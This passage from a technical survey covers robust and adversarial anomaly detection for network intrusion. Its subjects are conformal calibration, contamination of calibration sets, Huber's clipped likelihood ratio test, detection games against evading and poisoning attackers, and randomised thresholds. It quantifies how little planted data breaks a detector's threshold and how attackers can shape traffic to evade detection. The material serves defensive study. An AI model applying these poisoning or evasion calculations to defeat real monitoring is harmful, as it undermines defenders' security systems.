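A small budget also needs a large calibration set. The "+1" in the formula, which *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) describes as necessary for the exact guarantee, makes the smallest possible p-value $1/(n+1)$ rather than zero. A detector with a budget of 0.005% therefore needs at least 19,999 calibration records before it can raise any alarm.

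Even then, the guarantee holds only on average over possible calibration sets. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) criticises the usual reliance on this average, because a user has only one calibration set and may be unlucky with it. With 19,999 records and a budget of 0.005%, the threshold is the highest calibration score. The false-alarm rate then has a 37% chance of exceeding the budget and a 14% chance of exceeding twice the budget. To be 95% sure of staying within the budget, the defender needs about 60,000 records. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) develops p-values with this stronger guarantee, and a confidence bound on the false-alarm rate that holds at every threshold simultaneously.

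The proof also requires new benign events to resemble the calibration records, and drift breaks this assumption. Araz and Spannowsky simulated a modest drift by rescaling benign scores by 25%, which doubled the false-alarm rate from its nominal 5%. Giving more weight to the calibration records that resemble the new data brought the rate back to about 4.5%. This correction is exact only if the defender knows how much more common each kind of record has become, which the defender usually has to estimate. In particle physics, where a false alarm is a false discovery, calibrating without the correction made ordinary background in public benchmark data look like an excess of about 46 standard deviations.

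Conformal p-values should be spread almost evenly between 0 and 1 on benign data, so a surplus of small values among events known to be benign shows that the calibration no longer fits.

Calibrating each kind of traffic separately can solve the backup problem, because the detector then compares backups only with other backups. In another simulation by Araz and Spannowsky, pooled calibration looked correct overall, but the average p-value ranged from 0.33 in one group to 0.66 in another, when it should have been about 0.5 in each. Separate calibration corrected this. However, each group needs its own 20,000 records to support a false-alarm budget of 0.005%, and an attacker who can disguise an intrusion as a backup will have it judged by the threshold for backups.

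### When the calibration set is contaminated

An attacker who can add records to the calibration set can raise the threshold by planting extreme scores. Suppose the attacker plants a share ε of the records, all with scores above the threshold. These use up part of the share φ that the rule allows above the threshold, so the false-alarm rate falls to

$$\frac{\varphi-\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

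The table shows the effect for a budget of 1% and normally distributed benign scores, counting only high scores as anomalous.

| Planted share of calibration set | Threshold in standard deviations | Actual false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.33 | 1% |
| 0.5% | 2.57 | 0.50% |
| 0.9% | 3.09 | 0.10% |
| 0.99% | 3.72 | 0.01% |
| 1% or more | as high as the attacker likes | 0 |

The fall in false alarms is bad news here, because the same change lets larger attacks through.

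Zhang, Zhang and He (2026), in *Split Conformal Interval Length under Huber Contamination*, prove the corresponding result for prediction intervals, which are ranges meant to contain a future value with a chosen probability. The interval's worst-case length becomes infinite exactly when the contaminated share of the calibration set reaches the permitted error rate. The theorem is about intervals rather than alarms, but their length depends on the same quantile that sets an alarm threshold.

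The breakdown point of a calibrated threshold is therefore the false-alarm budget. At a budget of 0.005%, an attacker can move the threshold arbitrarily far by planting only 50 records in a million. By contrast, 10% contamination raises a threshold of three scaled MADs only to 3.6 standard deviations. The defender can either assume the shape of the tail or estimate it from the few most extreme records, which are the easiest for an attacker to supply.

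Planting low scores has a much smaller effect. It lowers the threshold but raises the false-alarm rate only to $\varphi/(1-\varepsilon)$, so 5% contamination turns a rate of 1% into 1.05%. A defender who knows ε can cancel this effect by calibrating to $\varphi(1-\varepsilon)$ instead of φ. Zhang and colleagues show that no weaker correction works in every case.

Most research on the subject concerns contamination that nobody planned. Anomalies that slip into a calibration set by accident usually have high scores, and Bashari and colleagues prove that they then make the detector too cautious about raising alarms. If the set contains $n_0$ benign records and $n_1$ outliers, and $G$ is the expected share of the outliers that score no higher than the threshold, then

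$$P(\hat p\le\varphi)\;\le\;\varphi-\frac{n_1}{n_0+1}\,(1-\varphi-G).$$

With 950 benign records, 50 outliers, a target of 2% and a $G$ of 80%, the false-alarm rate is at most 1.05%. If the outliers score lower than benign records, the last bracket becomes negative and the rate can exceed the target.

Removing the highest scores before calibrating can exclude attacks, but it also discards benign scores and so lowers the threshold too far. If a defender discards the top 5% of a clean calibration set and then allows 1% of the rest above the threshold, the actual false-alarm rate is $0.05+0.01\times0.95$, or 5.95%.

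Bashari and colleagues propose having people label the highest-scoring records, for example the top 50, and removing only confirmed outliers. They prove that the false-alarm rate then stays within $\varphi+1/(n_0+1)$ if the number of labels is at most $\varphi(n+1)$ and any remaining outliers still tend to score high. They tested the method on three collections of tabular data and six of images. The table gives averages for the image collections with 5% contamination and a target false-alarm rate of 1%, with detection shown relative to calibrating on the uncleaned set.

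| Calibration set | False-alarm rate | Relative detection |
|---|---|---|
| Contaminated set, unchanged | 0.4% | 1.00 |
| All outliers removed (impossible in practice) | 0.9% | 1.96 |
| Top 5% of scores removed | 3.6% | 4.16 |
| Confirmed outliers among the top 50 removed | 0.8% | 1.79 |
| Only the benign records among 50 drawn at random | 0% | 0 |

Fifty labels were enough to recover most of the lost detection while keeping false alarms within the target. Using them to build a small clean calibration set was useless, because the smallest possible p-value with 50 records is about 2%, too large to trigger an alarm at a 1% target. Simple trimming detected the most, but only by producing more than three times the permitted false alarms.

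Accidental contamination can be large compared with a typical budget. Patra and Ben Taieb (2025), in *An Evidence-Based Post-Hoc Adjustment Framework for Anomaly Detection Under Data Contamination*, report a median anomaly share of 5% across 57 benchmark datasets, though real network traffic may contain far fewer anomalies. Their method adjusts a detector's scores using evidence from a second source, such as another detector, and doesn't require a value for ε. It improves the ranking of events, but the defender must still choose the threshold.

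The harm from contamination depends on which error matters more. In a simulation by Araz and Spannowsky, 5% contamination with high scores lowered the false-alarm rate from a nominal 5% to about 0.9%. They say the method "fails safe", which is reasonable for physicists, who would rather miss a particle than announce one that doesn't exist. It is less safe in intrusion detection, where the missed events are attacks. Araz and Spannowsky also warn that the false-alarm guarantee can fail if the contamination is adversarial or gets into the detector's training data.

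Labelling helps against crude planting because an analyst inspects the most extreme records first. But with a million calibration records and a budget of 0.005%, the theorem allows only 50 labels. If an attacker plants 100 extreme records, the analyst can remove only 50 of them, and the other 50 are enough to break the threshold. The attacker can also plant odd but harmless requests, which an analyst would correctly label as benign and keep.

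### Guaranteeing a detection rate instead

Conformal calibration controls false alarms but doesn't guarantee a detection rate. *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2018) presents a method for detecting "aliens", which are examples from categories that don't appear in the training data, such as unfamiliar insect species in a survey of freshwater samples. The method guarantees that the detector catches, say, 90% of aliens, but doesn't limit how many false alarms it raises.

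It needs a clean dataset and an unlabelled mixture in which a known share ε of records are aliens. Let $F_0(t)$, $F_m(t)$ and $F_a(t)$ be the shares of clean records, mixture records and aliens that score at most $t$. Since the mixture consists of clean records and aliens, $F_m=(1-\varepsilon)F_0+\varepsilon F_a$, and therefore

$$F_a(t)=\frac{F_m(t)-(1-\varepsilon)F_0(t)}{\varepsilon}.$$

The defender can thus estimate how aliens score without identifying any. The defender then sets the threshold at the highest $t$ for which $F_a(t)$ is at most the permitted miss rate $q$. Suppose ε is 10%, and 95% of clean records and 86% of the mixture score below a given threshold. Then $F_a=(0.86-0.9\times0.95)/0.1=0.05$, so the detector catches 95% of aliens with a false-alarm rate of 5%.

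The division by ε magnifies sampling errors. To keep the miss rate within $q+\gamma$ with probability $1-\delta$, the theorem asks for more than

$$n=\frac12\,\ln\!\left(\frac{2}{1-\sqrt{1-\delta}}\right)\frac{1}{\gamma^2}\left(\frac{2-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}\right)^2$$

records in each dataset. With γ and δ both at 5%, this is about 315,000 records if 10% of the mixture are aliens and 35 million if 1% are. If one event in 100,000 is an attack, it is about 35 trillion. The bound was fairly loose in experiments, but a requirement that grows with $1/\varepsilon^2$ is still ill-suited to rare attacks.

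A defender who doesn't know ε can use an upper bound ε′, provided that aliens tend to score higher than clean records. The detection guarantee survives, but false alarms can rise steeply. Substituting ε′ into the formula gives

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon'}\,F_a+\Big(1-\frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon'}\Big)F_0 ,$$

so the method treats some benign records as aliens and tries to catch them too. If the true share is 10% and the bound is 11%, benign records make up one eleventh of the supposed aliens. To miss at most 5% of the supposed aliens, the detector must flag at least 45% of benign events, even if it separates real aliens from benign events perfectly. With a bound of 20%, it must flag at least 90%.

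The experimental results are consistent with this calculation. On six standard datasets, with accurate values of ε and a target detection rate of 95%, false-alarm rates ranged from 3.6% to 26.9%. When Liu and colleagues overstated ε by 0.2 to 1 percentage points, false-alarm rates rose by 1 to 33.6 points, while detection rose by only 1 to 5 points. In a later version of the paper, *PAC Guarantees and Effective Algorithms for Detecting Novel Categories* (2022), Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues compared nine ways of estimating ε from the data and found several usable.

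The guarantee also assumes that future aliens come from the same distribution as those in the mixture. The 2018 paper acknowledges that this assumption makes the guarantee unsuitable for adversarial settings. An attacker can let the defender learn the threshold from one kind of attack and then switch to a different kind.

### Judging a detector by how many alarms are real

Cárdenas and colleagues plot the detection rate against the probability that an alarm is real, with a separate curve for each plausible attack rate, in what they call an intrusion detector operating characteristic. An evaluator needs both quantities, because a detector that rarely raises an alarm can miss most attacks even if nearly all its alarms are real.

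A defender who examines events in batches can also keep the expected share of alarms that are false at or below a chosen level $q$. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the $m$ p-values in a batch from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank $i$ at which the p-value is at most $iq/m$, and flags every event up to that rank. Bates and colleagues proved that this guarantee holds with conformal p-values. In a simulation by Araz and Spannowsky with 200 candidates, ten of them real signals, and a $q$ of 10%, the procedure found all ten and flagged two others. Flagging every event with a p-value below 5% would have produced nine or ten false alarms on average.

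The procedure limits the share of alarms that are false only on average over many batches. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) derives upper bounds on that share in a particular batch. The bounds hold simultaneously for all cutoffs, so an analyst can choose the cutoff after seeing the p-values.

Rare attacks again require a lot of calibration data. An attack that outscores all $n$ calibration records gets a p-value of $1/(n+1)$. *Beyond Validity* (2026) shows that such attacks are certain to trigger alarms on their own only when $1/(n+1)$ is at most $q$ times the share of anomalies. If one event in 100,000 is an attack, the defender needs about 200,000 calibration records when half of all alarms may be false ($q = 0.5$), and about a million when only a tenth may be ($q = 0.1$).

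An adaptive attacker can reduce the share of alarms that are real. If a detector catches 90% of attacks and flags 0.005% of harmless events, and one event in 100,000 is an attack, 15% of its alarms are real. If intruders disguise half of their attacks and attack half as often, the share falls to 4%. If they also send enough harmless but suspicious events to double the false-alarm rate, it falls to 2%. Cárdenas and colleagues show that an intruder who minimises this share attacks as rarely as their model allows, while one who maximises the defender's expected cost usually attacks as often as possible. The worst case depends on the measure, so a defender has to choose the measure first.

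One test applied the worst-case cost method to a detector that flags programs run with unusually long inputs. The data came from a 1998 US military evaluation of intrusion detectors and covered two weeks, with 81,108 program runs and 13 attacks. A length threshold of 399 caught every attack with 23 false alarms, while a threshold of 773 caught ten attacks with no false alarms. With a cost of 850 for each missed attack and 100 for each false alarm, the lower threshold had a slightly lower cost, at 28 per thousand runs compared with 31.

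Cárdenas and colleagues then allowed for an intruder who could disguise 10% of attacks and make one benign run in 10,000 raise an alarm. Under these assumptions, the higher threshold was better. On three other weeks of data, its cost was 27 per thousand runs, compared with 69 for the lower threshold.

That choice was close, since both thresholds had a worst-case loss of about 52. If the evaluators had assumed that the intruder could disguise only 5% of attacks, they would have chosen the lower threshold. Much of the extra loss in the other weeks came from users running ordinary programs, such as the text-search tool grep, with long inputs, and none of it came from an adaptive intruder.

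## Robust hypothesis tests as games against the worst distribution

Cárdenas and colleagues compare existing detectors by their worst-case performance. A defender who can state exactly what the adversary may do can also compute the detector whose worst-case performance is best. This connects robust statistics to game theory, because the defender plays a game against the adversary, choosing a test while the adversary chooses a distribution.

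### The likelihood ratio test

Suppose a detector collects several readings from one source, such as a user's session, and has to decide whether the source is benign or an attack. Benign readings have probability density $p_0$ and attack readings have density $p_1$. The likelihood ratio of a reading,

$$r(x)=\frac{p_1(x)}{p_0(x)},$$

is how many times more likely the reading is under attack. The likelihood ratio test adds up the logarithms of these ratios and raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold. If both densities are correct, no other test detects more attacks at the same false-alarm rate.

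Let benign readings follow a normal distribution $P_0$ with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let attack readings follow $P_1$, the same distribution shifted to a mean of 1. The log ratio for a reading $x$ is then $x-\tfrac12$, so an average attack reading adds 0.5 to the evidence. A single reading of 10 adds 9.5, as much as 19 average attack readings. An attacker can exploit the same weakness with one reading of −9, which subtracts 9.5 and cancels the evidence from 19 average attack readings.

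### Huber's clipped test

*Minimax Robust Detection* (Fauß, Zoubir and Poor, 2021) dates the field of robust detection to a 1965 paper by Huber. Huber applied the contamination model to both hypotheses, so that benign readings come from a mixture $(1-\varepsilon)P_0+\varepsilon H_0$ and attack readings from a mixture $(1-\varepsilon)P_1+\varepsilon H_1$. The adversary chooses $H_0$ and $H_1$ freely. Here ε is a share of the readings under test, not of the training data.

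Huber proved that these two sets of mixtures contain a least favourable pair, $Q_0$ and $Q_1$, the hardest pair to tell apart. The best test against both sets is the likelihood ratio test between $Q_0$ and $Q_1$. Its ratio is the original ratio $r$, limited to the range from $c'$ to $c$.

Saha and Ramdas (2024), in *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives*, set out the construction. The density of $Q_0$ is

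$$q_0(x)=\begin{cases}(1-\varepsilon)\,p_0(x) & \text{if } r(x)<c,\\[2pt] (1-\varepsilon)\,p_1(x)/c & \text{if } r(x)\ge c.\end{cases}$$

The adversary adds contamination only where readings already look like attacks, and adds just enough to hold the ratio down to $c$. The total probability must be 1, which determines $c$:

$$P_0(r<c)+\frac{P_1(r\ge c)}{c}=\frac{1}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

In the example with ε = 0.05, the right-hand side is 1.0526. If clipping starts at a reading of 1.45, the log ratio there is 0.95 and $c$ is 2.59. Then $P_0(r<c)$ is 0.926 and $P_1(r\ge c)$ is 0.326, so the left-hand side is $0.926+0.326/2.59$, or about 1.053, which matches the right-hand side. The upper limit on the log ratio is therefore about 0.95, and by symmetry the lower limit is about −0.95. With these limits, a planted reading of 10 adds 0.95 to the evidence instead of 9.5.

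The limits tighten as ε grows, from ±1.58 at 1% contamination to ±0.62 at 10% and ±0.23 at 20%. They reach zero at 27.7%, because $Q_0$ and $Q_1$ are then identical and no test can separate them. Fauß and colleagues compare this contamination level to the breakdown point of an estimate, but it depends on how far apart the two original distributions are, not on the choice of test. If the attack readings had a mean of 3 instead of 1, the limits would reach zero at 46%.

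### Why the clipped test is an equilibrium

Let $C(\delta;P,P')$ be the cost of errors when the defender uses test $\delta$, benign readings follow $P$ and attack readings follow $P'$. If $\delta^*$ is the clipped test, then for every other test $\delta$ and every permitted pair $(P,P')$

$$C(\delta^*;P,P')\;\le\;C(\delta^*;Q_0,Q_1)\;\le\;C(\delta;Q_0,Q_1).$$

This is the saddle-point property. The left inequality means that the adversary can't increase the clipped test's loss by switching from the least favourable pair to another pair of distributions. The right one means that the defender can't reduce the loss against the least favourable pair by switching to another test. The clipped test and the least favourable pair therefore form a Nash equilibrium of a zero-sum game.

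At equilibrium, the most harmful readings planted in benign data resemble real attack readings. A planted reading of 10 has the same effect on the clipped test as one of 1.45, but if an adversary always planted readings of 10, the defender could ignore them. The least favourable contamination leaves no such pattern, and 99% of it lies between 1.45 and 4, where real attack readings are common. Fauß and colleagues point out that the worst outliers in detection imitate the other hypothesis, whereas in estimation they are extreme values.

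The same pair is least favourable for every threshold and any number of readings. This holds even if the readings are dependent, as long as the distribution of each one, given the earlier ones, stays within the permitted set. An adversary therefore gains nothing by watching the stream and adapting the contamination.

### What clipping costs

The table compares the two tests on 20 readings. Each test raises an alarm when the total log ratio is above zero. The false-alarm rate and the missed-attack rate are equal by symmetry.

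| Test | Error rate on clean data | Worst error rate with 5% contamination |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary likelihood ratio | 1.3% | about 65% |
| Clipped likelihood ratio | 1.7% | 5.3% |

The ordinary test fails whenever at least one of the 20 readings is an extreme planted one, which happens 64% of the time. On clean data, the clipped test needs roughly 12% more readings than the ordinary test to reach the same very low error rate. Overestimating ε raises this figure. It reaches about 58% when the limits are close to zero, where the clipped test only counts how many readings exceed 0.5.

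The guarantee requires more readings when the allowed false-alarm rate is small. To keep both error rates at 0.005%, the ordinary test needs 61 clean readings. The clipped test needs about 117 to guarantee the same rates under 5% contamination, so the defender waits nearly twice as long before deciding.

A test on a single reading can't meet such a budget without randomness. If some value always raises an alarm, the adversary can make 5% of benign readings take that value, so the worst-case false-alarm rate is at least 5%. The defender has to combine readings or raise alarms at random. Fauß and colleagues describe a different robust test that treats many readings as exactly neutral. Its worst-case false-alarm rate is 12.5% if neutral readings never raise an alarm and 50.7% if they always do, and only a random choice can produce a rate in between. They see heavy reliance on such random choices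 as a sign that the defender has allowed for too much contamination.

Huber's theory doesn't provide a way to set the threshold for a chosen false-alarm level. Saha and Ramdas provide one by adjusting the clipped ratios so that their running product, which starts at 1, can't grow on average while the source is benign. The probability that such a product ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most α, so with α at 0.005%, the detector raises an alarm when the product reaches 20,000. The chance that a benign source ever causes an alarm is then at most α, however long the detector runs, which is a stronger guarantee than a false-alarm rate per decision. The guarantee holds even if the adversary chooses each contaminated reading after seeing the earlier ones.

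Their method also covers families of benign and attack distributions, which matters because a defender rarely knows the exact attack distribution. *Beyond least-favorable distribution pairs* (2026) develops a sequential test for readings with finitely many possible values. The test is meant to adapt to the distribution the detector faces, rather than being designed only for the worst pair of distributions.

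### Other ways to limit the adversary

Huber's model suits a few faulty sensors or planted records, because with ε = 5% it leaves 95% of readings untouched and lets the other 5% take any value. An attacker trying to evade detection usually changes every reading a little instead. Suppose an exploit always sends requests of 600 characters and the attacker shortens all of them to 590. Huber's model can't describe this for any ε below 100%, since it requires some requests to stay at 600.

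Total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, also ignores how far an observation moves. A change from 600 to 590 characters counts as much as a change from 600 to 6. *From Asymptotic to Finite-Sample Minimax Robust Hypothesis Testing* (2026) derives the least favourable pair for total variation neighbourhoods, and the best test is again a clipped likelihood ratio.

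The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that readings must move to turn one into the other, so the change from 600 to 590 has a distance of 10. With the same budget of 10, the attacker could shorten 5% of the requests by 200 characters each, but not by 500. *Robust Hypothesis Testing with Wasserstein Uncertainty Sets* (2021) places a Wasserstein neighbourhood around each of two sets of recorded data and finds the test with the smallest worst-case risk. The defender therefore needs recorded attacks, but no formula for either distribution.

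A defender may also suspect that the model is slightly wrong everywhere. A density band allows for this by setting lower and upper limits on the density at each point. *Old Bands, New Tracks* (2015) gives criteria for this model's least favourable pairs. The resulting test may reduce the weight of strong evidence without capping it, or it may ignore readings that only weakly favour one side. Ignoring weak evidence makes sense when small model errors affect every reading, because they would otherwise add up. *Asymptotically Minimax Robust Hypothesis Testing* (2017) describes clipped tests as the usual choice against outliers, but reports that the best test ignores weak evidence for a broad class of other neighbourhoods, so a test designed for outliers can be the wrong choice against small, systematic changes.

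### A game with a limit on distortion

Barni and Tondi (2014), in *Source Distinguishability under Distortion-Limited Attack*, model evasion more directly. A benign source $X$ and an attack source $Y$ each produce a sequence of $n$ independently drawn symbols. The attacker alters a sequence from $Y$, changing it by at most $L$ per symbol on average. The defender sees only the resulting sequence and considers only how often each symbol occurs. The defender's false-alarm rate must not exceed $2^{-\lambda n}$, where $\lambda$ sets how quickly this bound falls as $n$ grows.

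At the equilibrium, the defender computes how far the observed frequencies $P$ lie from the benign probabilities $P_X$, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence

$$D(P\,\|\,P_X)=\sum_a P(a)\log_2\frac{P(a)}{P_X(a)},$$

and raises an alarm when it exceeds λ, apart from a correction that vanishes for long sequences. The attacker makes this divergence as small as the distortion limit allows. The defender's rule is asymptotically the best one whatever the attacker does, which game theorists call a dominant strategy. It also doesn't depend on $Y$. Huber's test needs a model of the attack, but this one is an anomaly detector in the ordinary sense, with an anomaly score and a threshold.

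Suppose 10% of benign requests and 40% of an attack's requests are long, and the attacker can shorten requests. If the detector examines 100 requests, a threshold of 0.143 bits keeps its false-alarm rate within 0.005%. It then accepts up to 25 long requests, so an attacker with the typical 40 long requests has to shorten only 15. With 10,000 requests, the threshold can be 100 times lower for the same false-alarm limit. The detector then accepts at most about 11.4% long requests, so the attacker has to shorten about 29 of every 100.

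As sequences get longer and λ approaches zero, the number the attacker has to shorten approaches 30 in 100. In general, the attacker makes the two sources indistinguishable when

$$\mathrm{EMD}(P_Y,P_X)\le L .$$

The earth mover's distance (EMD) is the smallest average cost of turning one distribution into the other. When the cost is itself a distance, the EMD is the Wasserstein distance. Barni and Tondi call the EMD between the two sources their security margin. With two symbols and a cost of 1 per altered symbol, it is the difference between the sources in the frequency of either symbol, which is 0.3 here.

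The same amount of random noise would do far less harm. If a faulty logger recorded 30% of the requests wrongly at random, the share of long requests in the attack would rise from 40% to 46%, further from the benign 10%. A test that works despite a given amount of random noise may therefore fail against an attacker who makes the same number of changes.

### When the attacker also corrupts the training data

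The defender usually has to learn $P_X$ from a training sequence. Barni and Tondi show that the security margin stays the same if this sequence is clean and grows in proportion to the test sequence. The attacker still gains at any fixed λ, because the defender has to allow for errors in the learned frequencies.

In *Adversarial Source Identification Game with Corrupted Training*, Barni and Tondi (2017) also let the attacker poison the training sequence. The defender knows what share α of the sequence is fake, but not which records. To respect the false-alarm limit under every attack, the defender has to consider every way of removing a share α from the training data. If any such removal leaves data that match the test sequence, the defender must not raise an alarm. This rule is again a dominant strategy.

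The attacker thus benefits twice, first from the fake records and then from the defender's caution about them. If the attacker in the example turns 5% of the training records from short requests into long ones, the share of long requests in training rises from 10% to 15%. The defender can't rule out that the attacker instead turned 5% of the records from long to short, so the share of long requests in benign traffic could be as high as 20%. An attack with 20% long requests therefore passes.

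The blinding corruption level is Barni and Tondi's term for the share of corrupted records that makes reliable detection impossible. For very long sequences, their rule gives the following values in the example.

| Attack requests shortened, per 100 | Share of fake records if the attacker adds them | Share if the attacker replaces real ones |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23.1% | 15% |
| 10 | 16.7% | 10% |
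| 20 | 9.1% | 5% |
| 30 | 0 | 0 |

Poisoning and evasion can substitute for each other, so a defender who limits only one may gain little. Replacement is the stronger attack because every replaced record removes a real one, and Barni and Tondi also find it stronger in general. The top row matches the limits of Huber's test. For a total variation distance $T$ between the two sources, here 0.3, the contamination model breaks down at $T/(1+T)$, or 23.1%, and the total variation model at $T/2$, or 15%.

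### An attacker who causes false alarms too

Tondi, Merhav and Barni (2018), in *Detection Games Under Fully Active Adversaries*, let the attacker alter benign sequences as well, in order to cause false alarms. The distortion limits are $\Delta_0$ for benign sequences and $\Delta_1$ for attacks. If the measure of distortion is a true distance, the attacker makes the sources indistinguishable when

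$$\mathrm{EMD}(P_0,P_1)\le\Delta_0+\Delta_1 .$$

The outcome depends only on the sum of the fractions of benign and attack requests that the attacker can alter. In the running example, an attacker who can alter 10 of every 100 benign requests needs to alter only 20 of every 100 attack requests instead of 30. With a fixed false-alarm limit, altering 20 is enough even if the attacker never touches benign traffic, because the detector has to tolerate every benign sequence that the attacker might have altered.

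The paper also presents an attack that is asymptotically the best against any detector that uses only symbol frequencies. The attacker picks at random among the permitted patterns of changes, without knowing the detector or either source. This works because the number of patterns grows much more slowly than the error rates shrink, so having to guess the right pattern lowers the chance of success only slightly by comparison. On short sequences the reduction can be large. With two symbols and 100 observations, the proof allows the random attack to succeed about 10,000 times less often than the best one. Attackers who know the detector have good reason to use a more direct attack.

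All of these games assume independent symbols and a defender who ignores their order. Real network traffic has strong patterns over time, so an attacker who gets the frequencies right may still get the order wrong, and a detector that examined the order could detect the attack. Tondi and colleagues suggest extending the analysis to statistics that depend on order.

### Equilibrium curves

A ROC curve shows the detection rate at each false-alarm rate, usually for attacks that don't react to the detector. Hu, Chen and Zhu (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Neyman-Pearson Detection to Combat Strategic Evasion*, draw the curve for an attacker who adapts to it. Each point gives the two rates at the equilibrium of a game, so a defender can see the detection rate to expect against such an attacker at a tolerable false-alarm rate.

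Their attacker sits between the user and the detector and can change messages by any amount, but pays a penalty of κ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the altered and the original messages. The attacker thus weighs the benefit of evasion against its cost instead of facing a fixed limit. A "passive" detector applies the ordinary likelihood ratio test and doesn't expect any changes. If it would catch a share $D$ of unaltered attacks, then after the attacker's best response it catches

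$$\frac{D\,e^{-1/\kappa}}{1-D+D\,e^{-1/\kappa}} .$$

For a $D$ of 90%, this is 77% when κ is 1, 55% when κ is 0.5 and 6% when κ is 0.2. The false-alarm rate stays the same, so the defender couldn't detect the loss from false-alarm statistics.

A "proactive" detector accounts for the attacker's likely changes when it estimates the probability that a user is benign, and raises an alarm if this probability is low enough. Hu and colleagues found that its equilibrium curve lay above the passive detector's and, over most of its range, above that of a robust detector based on density bands. The proactive detector requires the penalty κ and the proportion of abnormal users as inputs. The density-band detector doesn't require κ, and its performance is guaranteed against any distribution within the band, whatever the attacker's goal.

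The case study used 25,193 connection records from KDD Cup 1999, a dataset recorded on a simulated US Air Force network. Intrusions made up 47% of these records, far more than in real traffic. The detectors used only one feature, whether the log-in succeeded. It failed in about 97% of the intrusions and 29% of the normal connections, so a detector that flags every failed log-in has a false-alarm rate of 29%. To keep the false-alarm rate within 0.005% on single connections, a detector could flag only a tiny random share of the failed log-ins, and would catch fewer than two intrusions in 10,000 even if the attacker changed nothing. In a separate simulation with repeated observations, the passive and proactive detectors both approached perfect accuracy. The attacker's changes slowed the passive detector's gains in detection and the proactive detector's reduction in false alarms.

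## Randomised detection against an attacker who seeks reward

The attackers in the previous section either could change their data only up to a limit or incurred a penalty for changing it. A thief copying files out of a network can always send less, but then gets a smaller reward.

A thief who knows a fixed threshold can stay just below it. If a detector flags every hourly upload above 100 megabytes, the thief can send 99 megabytes an hour without raising an alarm. If the defender lowers the threshold to 50, the thief sends 49, and the detector flags many more ordinary users. Following up alerts predictably has the same weakness. The survey *Game theoretical modelling of network/cybersecurity* gives the example of a team that investigates only alerts about high-value machines, which leaves an intruder free to attack moderately valuable ones.

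Now suppose the threshold is 50 megabytes half the time and 100 the other half, and the thief gains nothing from an upload that raises an alarm. An upload of 99 megabytes gets through half the time, so it yields 49.5 megabytes on average, barely more than the 49 from a safe upload. This limits the thief almost as tightly as a permanent threshold of 50 would, but adds only half as many false alarms.

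Randomising doesn't always help. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) examines when a mixture of classifiers beats the best fixed one. In its simplest example, cheaters can disguise themselves well enough to pass either of two classifiers but not both, so an even mixture catches them half the time.

### When each side adapts once

In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) gave an early formal account of classification as a game and tested it on spam. Their spam filter combines the evidence from each word in an email into a score. The spammer inserts up to 20 harmless words, choosing those that lower the score most. The filter then adapts by computing, for each email it receives, which spam messages the spammer would have turned into that email.

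The test used 2,893 messages from a linguistics mailing list, 481 of them spam. The ordinary filter missed 94 spam messages before the attack and all 481 after it. The adapted filter missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail. But the test gave this filter exact details of what the spammer could do and at what cost, and the spammer didn't expect the filter to adapt.

When the game continued, the spammer and the filter never settled on fixed strategies. Words that the spammer added in one round became signs of spam in the next, so the spammer dropped them, and they soon looked innocent again. The filter's performance alternated between two levels. *No Convergence in Learned Eavesdropping-Detection Dynamics for BB84 Quantum Key Distribution* (2026) reports that detectors that look for eavesdroppers in the error rate of a quantum communication link similarly fail to converge. A detector that only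 reacts to this error rate stays one move behind the eavesdropper, however quickly it adapts. Random checkpoints removed one way of exploiting the timing but did not rule out a stealthy attack.

### Thresholds on the attacker's reward

Dritsoula and colleagues look for an equilibrium instead of a sequence of reactions. An attacker chooses an attack $v$, described by its features, and receives

$$U_A = R(v) - c_d\,\mathbf 1[\text{alarm}],$$

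where $R(v)$ is the reward from the attack and $c_d$ is the cost of detection. The attacker keeps the reward even if the detector raises an alarm. The defender receives

$$U_D = -U_A - \frac{1-p}{p}\,c_{fa}\,F,$$

where $p$ is the probability that a user is an attacker, $c_{fa}$ is the cost of a false alarm and $F$ is the false-alarm rate. Benign users don't play strategically, and produce the features $v$ with a known probability $P_N(v)$.

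The defender may use any rule that assigns each possible $v$ to "alarm" or "no alarm". With ten yes-or-no features there are 1,024 possible values of $v$ and $2^{1024}$ rules, a number with 309 digits. Dritsoula and colleagues prove that the defender loses nothing by considering only 1,025 of them, those that raise an alarm when the reward $R(v)$ reaches a threshold. The proof has three steps:

1. The payoffs depend on the defender's strategy only through the probability of an alarm for each $v$.
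2. At equilibrium, an attack with a higher reward is at least as likely to raise an alarm as one with a lower reward, provided benign users sometimes produce both.
3. A random choice among thresholds on the reward can produce any set of alarm probabilities that never falls as the reward rises.

The anomaly score here is the reward an attacker would get from the event. Unlike the detectors in earlier sections, this one gives a low score to a statistically odd event that is useless to an attacker.

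If the attacker's equilibrium payoff is $V$, the alarm probability for a reward $r$ above $V$ is

$$\pi(r)=\frac{r-V}{c_d},$$

as long as this doesn't exceed 1. Each extra unit of reward then brings an equal expected cost of detection, so all these attacks are equally good for the attacker. The defender must also be indifferent about whether to flag a given $v$. Flagging it gains $c_d$ times the probability $\alpha(v)$ that the attacker uses it, and costs $\frac{1-p}{p}c_{fa}P_N(v)$ in false alarms. Setting the two equal gives

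$$\alpha(v)=\frac{1-p}{p}\,\frac{c_{fa}}{c_d}\,P_N(v).$$

So the attacker copies only the benign behaviour that brings a high reward. Within that high-reward range, except at its two ends, the probability that an event is an attack is $c_{fa}/(c_{fa}+c_d)$, regardless of the event's details.

In a numerical example from the paper, a user can access a valuable server up to 100 times, and each access is worth 1 to an attacker. A benign user's number of accesses is binomial with mean 20. One user in five is an attacker. An attacker loses 120 if detected, and the defender loses 140 for a false alarm. Solving the equations gives $V=23$, and the attacker makes at least 23 accesses. The defender uses each threshold from 24 to 100 with probability 1/120 and raises no alarm the remaining 36% of the time.

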